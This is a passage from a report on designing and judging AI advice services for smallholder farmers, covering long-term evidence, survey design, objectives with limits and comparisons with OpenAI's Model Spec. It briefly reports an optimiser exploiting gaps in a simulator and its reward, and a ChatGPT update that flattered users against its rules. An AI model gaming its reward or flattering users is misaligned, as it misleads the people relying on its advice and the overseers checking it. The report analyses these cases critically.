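Adding measurements can also help when a new treatment changes how well an index predicts the outcome. Athey and colleagues give the example of an index that predicts purchases from clicks on informative advertisements. The index fails for clickbait advertisements, which attract clicks from people with no interest in the product. Measuring time spent on the seller's website would reveal part of the difference. An index trained on farmers who opened messages because they needed advice could fail in the same way once a developer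 starts writing messages to get farmers to open them.

Nobody can confirm Prentice's criterion without a trial that records the final outcome. If the outcome has no upper or lower limit and the treatment may affect it to an unknown extent through routes the early measurements miss, those measurements cannot rule out a long-run effect of any size. Outside knowledge can narrow the range. If a developer knows that these routes change the outcome by at most $60 a household, ignoring them causes an error of at most $60 a household.

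Athey and colleagues tested their index on a Californian job-training programme. In Riverside, the programme raised average employment over nine years by 6.4 percentage points. An index based on the first six quarters, with weights from three other sites in the state, predicted 6.1 points. Assuming that the early employment effect would last gave 11.7 points, which was too high because the effect faded. Predicting nine-year employment from the first six quarters is easier than predicting welfare from yield, since those quarters make up a sixth of the nine-year outcome.

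In a broader test, *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) compared index predictions with the measured long-run effects in nine long-running trials in developing countries. In a summary of the paper, Bernard, Lee and Wang report that the index underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, probably in part because it lacked some relevant early measurements. They suggest treating its predictions as a reasonable lower bound. That would be unsafe for farm advice that adds costs, because an index that omits those costs overestimates the benefit. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) also warns of overestimates when an unmeasured trait, like wealth in the maize example, affects both the early and the late outcomes.

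Online platforms have the most experience with short tests of this kind. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most participants thought effects rarely change direction between the short and the long run. At Netflix, two-week and two-month results would have led to the same decision in 95 percent of 200 experiments.

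The exceptions matter for farm chatbots because many involve the quality of content. When Facebook stopped filtering clickbait and similar material for a random group of users, they were more active after a month but less active after two years. When it sent only relevant notifications, time spent fell at first but was higher after a year. Even these long experiments compare early use with later use, so they provide little evidence about whether either tracks what users gain.

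### Ten years of livestock insurance in Kenya and Ethiopia

Very few studies of farm services have lasted long enough to compare early and late effects. Barrett, Jensen and colleagues (2024), in *Long-run Effects of Catastrophic Drought Insurance*, followed up the satellite-based livestock insurance described earlier. About ten years after first surveying 1,439 herding households in northern Kenya and southern Ethiopia, the researchers found 82 percent of them again.

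The study uses the discount coupons mentioned earlier as an instrumental variable, meaning that they were assigned at random, change whether people buy insurance, and affect them in no other way. Before each of six sales seasons between 2010 and 2015, the original team gave a randomly chosen 60 percent of households a coupon for 10 to 60 percent off the premium. Each coupon in the first three seasons raised the chance of buying by 12.3 percentage points. Dividing a coupon's effect on an outcome by that figure, as in the earlier chatbot example, gives the effect of insurance on households that bought because of a coupon.

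Earlier studies of the pilot had reported effects on herd size, milk income and distress sales (animals sold to get through a drought). None of these effects appeared at ten years, but an effect on schooling did. An estimated 28 percent of members of insured households had completed the schooling appropriate for their age, compared with about 12 percent in the comparison group.

Barrett and colleagues think the link comes from a change in the kind of animals families keep. Goats' estimated share of herd value fell by 23.5 percentage points, from 28 percent, as families moved towards camels and cattle. Children often herd goats, but adult men handle most camels, so the change left children with less work and more time for school. The move away from goats was visible by the end of the pilot, and the schooling gain emerged at about the same time or later, which fits this explanation.

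The result is encouraging but far from secure. The margin of error around the 17-point gain in schooling runs from almost zero to 33 points. The estimate also implies a gain of only about 2 points per coupon, which the researchers scale up about eightfold.

Boys do most of the goat herding and gained more years of schooling than girls, which supports the herding explanation. However, the difference between boys and girls was not significant on the main measure. Spillovers between neighbours are another concern. When the researchers accounted for neighbours' coupons, a separate estimated rise in full-time study disappeared, and some other schooling estimates became less precise.

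The choice of outcome also matters. The paper describes the share completing age-appropriate schooling as an outcome chosen in advance. But *Long-term Effects of Index-Based Livestock Insurance* (AEA RCT Registry, 2023), an entry dated more than a year after the last survey, instead lists the maximum years of education in the household. That measure rose by about two years, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 15 percent of the time.

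It is also unclear whether the early effects faded. When Barrett and colleagues applied their own method to the pilot years, they found no effect on herd size or cash income in those years either. At ten years, the estimated gain in milk income was as large as the comparison group's average milk income, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

*Reducing Child Labor through Risk Management* (Son, 2025) used the same coupons to study effects within a year of buying insurance. Insurance did not raise school enrolment or household income, but an extra season of it raised the share of children who were full-time students by 8.7 percentage points, mainly because fewer combined school with work. An evaluator who measured only enrolment would have missed this change. Children's use of time may therefore be a useful early surrogate for the later schooling gain, but the study does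 not prove this, and Barrett and colleagues found no clear early effect on children's time with their own method.

### Choosing measurements for the final outcome

Measurement errors do the most damage when they differ between the two groups. In the Odisha trial, farmers may have overstated their harvests out of politeness, while the satellite estimates tended to understate any gain. A larger sample corrects neither error and only makes a wrong figure look more certain. Researchers can check and correct for both errors by weighing the harvest on a random sample of plots in each group.

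Family labour has no market price, so a trial should record hours for each person and report the wage at which the gain disappears. The planting method in the earlier example adds $60 of profit for 30 days' work, so it benefits the family only if a day of its time is worth less than $2. Readers can then compare that wage with their own estimate of what the family's time is worth, which they couldn't do with only a net figure.

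The timing of a survey can reverse its result. Suppose a family consumes $60 a month for nine months and $30 a month in the three lean months. On new advice, it buys more inputs before the harvest and consumes $64 in normal months and $20 in lean ones. Its yearly total rises by $6, and a survey just after harvest would show a gain of almost 7 percent. With logarithmic utility, the family is as badly off as if its consumption had been 5 percent lower in every month. At least one survey needs to take place in the lean season.

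Soil has to be tested repeatedly at the same marked spots and depth. In the earlier example, taking ten samples on each visit measured the change in soil carbon to within 5.3 tonnes per hectare. If the values at each spot have a correlation of 0.8 between visits, returning to the same spots reduces this margin of error to 2.4 tonnes. A trial can reduce it further by averaging over many farms. With one marked spot on each of 300 farms per group, the margin for the difference between groups is about 0.6 tonnes, provided the soils in both groups would otherwise have changed alike. A gain of 0.27 tonnes a year would exceed this margin in the third year.

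### Why profit needs more farms than yield

For an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect δ at the usual 5 percent significance level, a trial with two equal groups needs about this many farms in each:

n = 15.7 × (σ / δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, which measures how much the outcome varies between farms. Suppose maize sells for $0.25 a kilogram and yields have a standard deviation of 800 kg per hectare, worth $200. Input costs vary independently of yields, with a standard deviation of $100. Profit then has a standard deviation of √(200² + 100²) = $224. The advice raises yield by 160 kg, worth $40, and adds $15 to costs, so profit rises by $25.

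| | Yield | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 800 kg | $224 |
| Gain to detect | 160 kg | $25 |
| Farms per group | 390 | 1,250 |
| Farms per group, if villages of 20 are assigned together | 1,140 | 3,640 |

The last row uses the factor of 2.9 from the earlier cluster-randomised trial example. Most of the difference arises because costs offset much of the gain without reducing the variation. If the advice added nothing to costs, detecting the gain in profit would require only about 490 farms per group before adjusting for clustering by village.

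Researchers can reduce the required sample size by adjusting for last season's profit. If its correlation with this season's profit is 0.5, the reduction is a quarter. They can also survey costs and labour for only a random part of the sample. That would seldom be enough to determine the effect on profit, but it could show that farmers are spending far more on inputs than the developer assumed.

### What a comparison of households misses

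A trial that advises a few hundred farmers does not change the market price, but a national service may. In a hypothetical district, farmers without advice sell 2,000 kg each, advice raises that amount by 10 percent, and each 1 percent of extra supply lowers the local price by 1.5 percent.

| Farmers advised | Price per kg | Revenue with advice | Revenue without advice | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
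| A handful | $0.250 | $550 | $500 | $500 |
| Half | $0.231 | $509 | $463 | $486 |
| All | $0.213 | $468 | – | $468 |

With half the district advised, a trial would show a gain of $46 from advice, although the average farmer earns $14 less than before because the price of maize has fallen. Families that buy maize benefit from the lower price, and they may be the poorer ones, so overall welfare could rise or fall. Where traders can easily move maize in and out of the district, the price would barely change. Measuring these effects requires randomising whole markets, advising a larger share of farmers in some than in others, and recording prices as well as harvests.

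Market effects can also be beneficial. Barrett and colleagues note that when drought forces many herders to sell at once, livestock prices collapse. If insurance reduced forced sales, uninsured neighbours might get better prices too, and a comparison of insured and uninsured households would miss that benefit.

Shared resources raise a similar problem. Kala, Balboni and Zou (2026), in *Climate Adaptation*, point out that irrigation may help farmers in the short term while depleting groundwater. One farmer's pump hardly affects the water table, but if advice leads a whole district to drill wells, the water table could fall for everyone, including the comparison group.

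Some effects appear only in bad years, as the results from Odisha suggest. If one season in five is bad, a two-season trial in one district has a 64 percent chance of including no bad season, and adding farmers there does not help because they share the same weather. Running the trial in five regions with independent weather would reduce that chance to 11 percent. Even the ten-year livestock study covered few payouts. In the three seasons that its main analysis uses, the insurance paid out only once in Kenya and never in Ethiopia, which limits the evidence for its finding that coverage itself mattered and the payouts did not.

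### Signs to watch after launch

A proxy that passed the test may stop tracking household welfare after launch, because the advice, the prices and the farmers all change. Surveying a random sample of households every year, at harvest and in the lean season, can show whether this is happening.

| Sign | What it may mean |
|---|---|
| Spending on inputs grows faster than the value of the harvest | The advice has gone past the economic optimum |
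| The same yield goes with lower consumption than in the original trial | The link between the proxy and the outcome has changed |
| More borrowers sell animals or take new loans to repay | High repayment hides distress |
| Families skip more meals before harvest, though yearly income is steady | The advice takes cash when food is short |
| Children or women work longer hours | The gain in profit depends on unpaid work |
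| Local crop prices fall as more farmers join | Market-wide effects are offsetting the gain |

Any of these could also result from drought or a rise in fertiliser prices. To tell the difference, a developer can keep a small random group on the earlier version of the service and compare it with everyone else. Facebook used such a group to find the delayed harm from clickbait. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment.

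The yearly sample has to include people who have stopped using the service. If 1,000 users earn an average of $400 and the 300 poorest, who average $250, leave, the average among those who remain is $464. A dashboard of active users would then show a 16 percent rise in income even though nobody earned more.

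## Writing, constraining and revising the objective

When a yearly survey shows that a target no longer tracks household welfare, the developer has to rewrite the target. This means adding the missing goals and deciding what the software should do when those goals conflict.

### Three fertiliser plans and five kinds of rule

A hypothetical family is choosing between three plans for a hectare of rain-fed maize. Nitrogen costs $1.50 a kilogram, and if the season fails, the family loses all the money it spent on nitrogen. The plans also leave different amounts of stalks on the field, which affects the soil. Profit means the gain over growing maize without fertiliser.

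| Plan | Nitrogen (kg) | Expected yield (kg) | Expected profit | Loss in a failed season | Change in soil carbon (t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 2,460 | $165 | $180 | −0.5 |
| B | 80 | 2,160 | $135 | $120 | −0.2 |
| C | 40 | 1,740 | $75 | $60 | +0.1 |

A yield target would pick plan A. The other rules give different answers.

| Rule | Setting | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of profit and soil | Carbon worth $95 a tonne | A |
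| Weighted sum of profit and soil | Carbon worth $120 a tonne | B |
| Highest profit under hard limits | Failed-season loss up to $130, carbon loss up to 0.2 t | B |
| Satisfactory level on every goal | Same limits, profit of at least $70, then the cheapest plan | C |
| Menu | Same limits | Farmer picks B or C |
| Ask first | Could the family bear a $120 loss? | B if yes, C if no |

A weighted sum puts a price on each goal and adds up the results. It always gives an answer, and it lets a large gain on one goal make up for a small loss on another, as most families would. But the prices are hard to set. Plan A earns $30 more than B and loses 0.3 tonnes more carbon, so A scores higher than B only if carbon is worth less than $100 a tonne. The western Kenyan estimates of what a tonne is worth to a farm run from $95 to $168, so either plan could be the better one. Including risk requires another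 price. With carbon at $120 a tonne, the choice moves from B to C if the penalty for each dollar lost in a failed season is above 40 cents.

Hard limits avoid putting a price on things the family cannot afford to lose, such as its food money. Lenders can also set a hard limit, by requiring repayments to cover costs. But hard limits are abrupt. A $130 limit on losses rules out a loss of $131, however profitable the plan, and gives no credit for reducing a loss of $129.

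A limit on an average also leaves individuals unprotected. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (2026) proposes dividing farms among several fertiliser models while capping the average prediction risk, and notes that the cap does not limit the risk to each farm. If ten farms lose $10 on average, nine may have lost nothing while one lost $100.

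Requiring a satisfactory level on every goal suits a developer who cannot rank the goals. The minimum quality standard for insurance is a simple example. However, several plans may meet every requirement, and the tie-break rule then determines which one is chosen. In the table, choosing the cheapest plan gives up $60 of expected profit.

The sacrifice is much smaller when the plans are close together. *Near-Optimal Nitrogen Recommendations for Precision Agriculture via Sequential Screening and Hierarchical Refinement* (2026) counts a recommendation as successful if it comes close enough to the best treatment in the same field trial. On the earlier response curve, where one season in four fails, any rate from 97 to 143 kg of nitrogen gives an expected profit within the value of 20 kg of grain of the maximum. Applying 97 kg instead of 120 lowers average profit by $5 but reduces the loss in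 a failed season by about $35. The study measures closeness by yield, which doesn't account for that saving.

A menu leaves the final choice to the farmer, who has more information about the household than the software does. Nigerian maize growers who saw the spread of returns did well with that information. But whoever writes the menu still controls which options it includes and their order. A fertiliser dealer could list plan A first and leave out plan C. A caller listening to recorded speech also may not remember more than two options.

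A system can also treat the family's goals as uncertain and ask about them when the answer would change its advice. In profit and soil combined, B is worth $24 more than C to a family with savings. Suppose B is worth $36 less than C to a family without savings, because a failed season would force it to sell an animal. If half of families have savings and the system cannot ask, it should recommend C to everyone. If it can ask, it can recommend B to those with savings, for an average gain of $12 across all families. If only one family in ten has savings, the average gain falls to $2.40, and the question may not be worth the farmer's time.

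### Systems that check or limit the advice

The English wheat system in *Grower-in-the-loop AI for Deployable Precision Fertilisation in Sustainable Agriculture* adds a fertiliser limit and human review to the profit target described earlier. Its developers calibrated the fertiliser rate set at sowing to reduce the money lost through wrong rates rather than the error in predicted yield. During the season, growers report problems such as a waterlogged field, and a language model reschedules the doses. The model can keep or reduce the season's total but not raise it, and an agronomist reviews every change before the grower receives it.

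In the 2025–26 season, the developers logged 17 practical constraints. Ten concerned weather or machinery, four concerned cost, and three concerned grain protein. The agronomist also reversed one proposal in which the model had wrongly applied rules for animal-feed wheat to milling wheat. One error in 18 cases is compatible with a true error rate from under 1 percent to about 27 percent, and errors that the agronomist missed would not appear in the log.

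The profit formula omits protein, although millers typically require 13 percent. In 2024–25, before the developers added in-season changes, protein was lower than under standard practice at all five trial sites. Four of the crops were below 13 percent under standard practice too, and the fifth stayed above it. A year later, the revised schedules kept a late dose of nitrogen, and protein no longer differed significantly at the two sites tested. Even so, one crop measured 12.9 percent, compared with 13.3 percent under standard practice. Adding the price millers pay for protein to the formula would address the problem directly. All the sites were English research plots or commercial farms, so the study provides no evidence about smallholders.

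A crop simulator can do part of the checking. *Agri-SAGE* (Balasubramaniam, Charan and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to draft a season's plan for maize and ran the plan in the simulator APSIM. The model then revised the plan using the simulated yield and signs of water or nitrogen stress. With ten years of weather from Mandya, in Karnataka, India, the best version averaged 9,262 kg per hectare, compared with 8,110 kg for the official package of practices.

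The simulator can expose a plan that would leave the crop short of water, but the objective is still yield. For the 2019 drought, one version added five tonnes of manure per hectare and deep tillage, and the score did not include the cost of either. Balasubramaniam and colleagues say future versions should include costs, profit and leaching. The comparison also makes the system look better than it would in use, because the model revised its plans using the whole season's actual weather, which no adviser has in advance.

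The same group's later system, *Agri-SCHOLAR*, makes decisions each week using only the weather so far, a simulated seven-day forecast and the record of a similar past year. It maximises profit minus environmental penalties. Its full formula includes the goals listed earlier and also subtracts a day's wage for each fertiliser or irrigation job and penalties for leaching and lost soil carbon.

The carbon penalty shows how a weight can change whom an adviser serves. It is set at $417 per tonne of carbon dioxide, an estimate of worldwide climate damage. This equals about $1,500 per tonne of carbon, roughly 13 times the $120 that a tonne was worth to the farm in the western Kenyan model. A family that followed advice based on this penalty would give up income for a benefit that goes mostly to other people. That might be good policy if someone paid the family, but it is a different objective from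 household welfare.

*Agri-SCHOLAR* also tests the search without the bounds set by its language model. With looser fixed limits, simulated profit rose by 2.5 percent, but the schedules included a dose of 2.8 kg of nitrogen per hectare, too small to spread evenly. With no upper limits, profit fell by 76 percent. In 2019 the optimiser applied 6,062 kg of nitrogen in the first week and got the same harvest as with bounds.

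The paper attributes both results to the optimiser exploiting gaps in the simulator and the reward. That explanation fits the tiny doses, because the score doesn't account for whether a farmer can spread them. The huge dose looks more like a failed search, because the score deducted about $3,900 (adjusted for purchasing power) for that nitrogen and the optimiser tested only about 90 schedules per search in the first week. Bounds help with both problems, but only the tiny doses reveal a fault in the objective.

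There was still no spending limit to reflect the cash a family would have at planting. In the irrigated region, simulated profit was 17 percent higher than under the official package, but production costs were 65 percent higher. All 11 seasons of maize at each of the two South Asian sites were simulated. Even the official package yielded about 6,500 kg per hectare in the irrigated simulations, whereas a government source that the paper cites projects about 3,700 kg for Indian maize. No farmer followed the advice in either study.

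### A specification for a maize advice service

For smallholders, the evidence supports a system that maximises profit within limits the household helps to set, and that asks questions when the answers would change its advice. The specification below applies this approach to a hypothetical service for rain-fed maize in one district.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Beneficiary | Everyone in the household that farms the plot. Sponsors, lenders and input sellers are not beneficiaries. |
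| Outcome | Consumption over three years, including the lean months, each member's working hours and health, and the soil's condition at the end. |
| Target | Highest expected profit at the prices this household faces, with family labour at 60 percent of the local wage. Value maize at the shop price if the family would otherwise buy it. |
| Limits | Recommend spending no more cash than the household has, and risking no more in a failed season than it could bear. Leave on the field all stalks that the family does not need for feed, fuel or income. Recommend only registered pesticides at the label dose. |
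| Questions and choices | Ask about cash, savings, maize purchases and how long the family expects to keep the plot. If two suitable plans differ in risk, describe both, starting with a failed season. |
| Refuse or refer | Give no dose if the crop or product is unknown. Refer poisoning to emergency services and requests for banned products to an extension officer. |
| Evidence required | Before launch: local trials of the response to nitrogen, and 300 test households with no broken limit. Before expansion: a randomised trial that measures profit, hours worked and lean-season consumption. |
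| Who may change it | A panel of women and men who farm in the district, an agronomist and a public official. Sponsors may propose changes but not vote. The panel publishes each change and the test cases it affects. |
| Review | After every harvest, and immediately if a subsidy ends or the price of nitrogen relative to maize moves by 25 percent. The specification lapses after two years unless the panel renews it. |

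Soil is treated as a limit because the available carbon values fall on both sides of the point where the advice changes. The limit is weak because a family that sells its stalks can still degrade its land, and only repeated soil tests would show the damage.

The price trigger is based on the earlier response curve. If the price of a kilogram of nitrogen rises 25 percent, from 6 to 7.5 kg of grain, the most profitable rate falls from 120 to 100 kg per hectare, and keeping the old rate reduces profit by only 15 kg of grain per hectare. If the price doubles, the most profitable rate falls to 40 kg, and keeping the old one reduces profit by 240 kg. A panel that reviews the advice after a 25 percent change will therefore act before the losses become serious.

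*KrishokTech* (Reza, Maria and colleagues, 2026) describes a Bengali advice system with similar refusal rules. Fixed rules outside the language model refer dangerous requests to a person, ask for the crop if a treatment question does not name one, and delete doses that official guidance does not support. In tests, the system asked for the crop in all 30 farmer questions that lacked it and let the other 170 proceed. It also caught 114 of 118 dose errors that the researchers had planted. Reza and colleagues did not measure effects on farms, and the rules do not account for what the farmer can afford.

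### Compared with the instructions for general-purpose models

Many farm chatbots run on general-purpose models, whose developers publish their own instructions. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision of the company's instructions, which are now based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits where people need protection.

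*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that combines hard limits with asking when goals are uncertain. The passage warns against following instructions only literally, optimising for immediate approval, and privately deciding what a person really wants. The model should point out overlooked consequences and leave the decision to the user. If a farmer asked how to get the highest yield, a model following this guidance would mention the cost of the last bags of fertiliser and the risk of a failed season, then help with whichever plan she chose.

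The main difference is that the Model Spec describes conduct, while the maize specification also names an outcome to measure. A general-purpose model serves people with unrelated aims, so no single outcome would suit them all. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one for models to pursue autonomously, partly because the company does not want to decide moral questions for everyone. A farm service built on such a model therefore has to define the household's welfare itself and check whether it improves.

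Mowshowitz observes that the five values often conflict and that many of the new examples give little guidance on hard cases because their answers are obvious. A maize service can avoid this by adding its own hard cases to the specification, such as choosing among plans A, B and C for a family with $130 to lose, and stating the advice it expects in each.

### Whether richer objectives are easier to bend

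A yield target is simple to audit, because anyone with the harvest records can check it. A richer objective has more settings, and a sponsor can adjust each one in its own favour. Five settings with three defensible values each produce 243 versions of the objective, and a fertiliser company could search for the version that sells the most fertiliser. It could choose plan A by valuing carbon at $95 a tonne and cite a published estimate in support.

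The objection is strongest against weighted sums and is a good reason to use few weights. It does not justify the yield target, because an auditor would confirm that plan A has the highest yield even if a $180 loss would ruin the family. Limits are easier to audit than weights. An auditor can invent 300 households with different budgets, request advice for each, and count the recommendations that exceed the household's budget. If there are none, the true violation rate for similar households is probably below 1 percent. The panel should also fix the settings before a trial begins and publish how the advice changes as those settings vary across their plausible range.

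Some manipulation would escape both measures. A dealer's agent could record a budget of $180 for a family that has $60, and the advice would then stay within a false limit. Auditors would have to phone a sample of farmers to detect this.

They also need to test what the system does, because a written rule does not guarantee compliance. *SpecEval* (2025) cites the ChatGPT update that flattered users even though OpenAI's rules already discouraged flattery. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the October 2026 version of those rules, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

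### Lessons for health and financial advice

Some of the farm findings rest on arithmetic that applies to any adviser, while others depend on local conditions.

| Farm finding | Lesson for other advisers | How far it transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Yield keeps rising after profit starts to fall | Do not pursue one test result or one year's investment return without counting costs and side effects | Far. The trial of heart drugs found a similar fault in medicine. |
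| A risky plan suits a family with $1,000 saved but not one with nothing | Ask about savings before recommending a risky investment | Far. The argument is about income, not crops, though the amounts will differ. |
| Two lending schemes in West Bengal had equal repayment but different effects on farm profit | Do not judge debt advice by on-time payments alone | Partly. The loans were for potato growers, and salaried borrowers may respond differently. |
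| In Malawi, most voucher farmers said they followed the advice, but hardly any applied the exact products | Check what patients take instead of relying on what they report | Partly. The warning applies, but the size of the gap may not. |
| Personalised crop messages did no better than generic ones | Test whether personal advice helps before paying for it | Little. Allergies and other medicines can make generic health advice dangerous. |

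Farm advice is also easier to revise than much health or financial advice. A farmer sees the harvest within months and can change the plan next season, whereas someone saving for retirement may not discover a bad objective for 30 years, and a patient may not get a second chance. Where harm is sudden or irreversible, regular revision offers less protection, so developers have to rely more on hard limits and on testing before launch.
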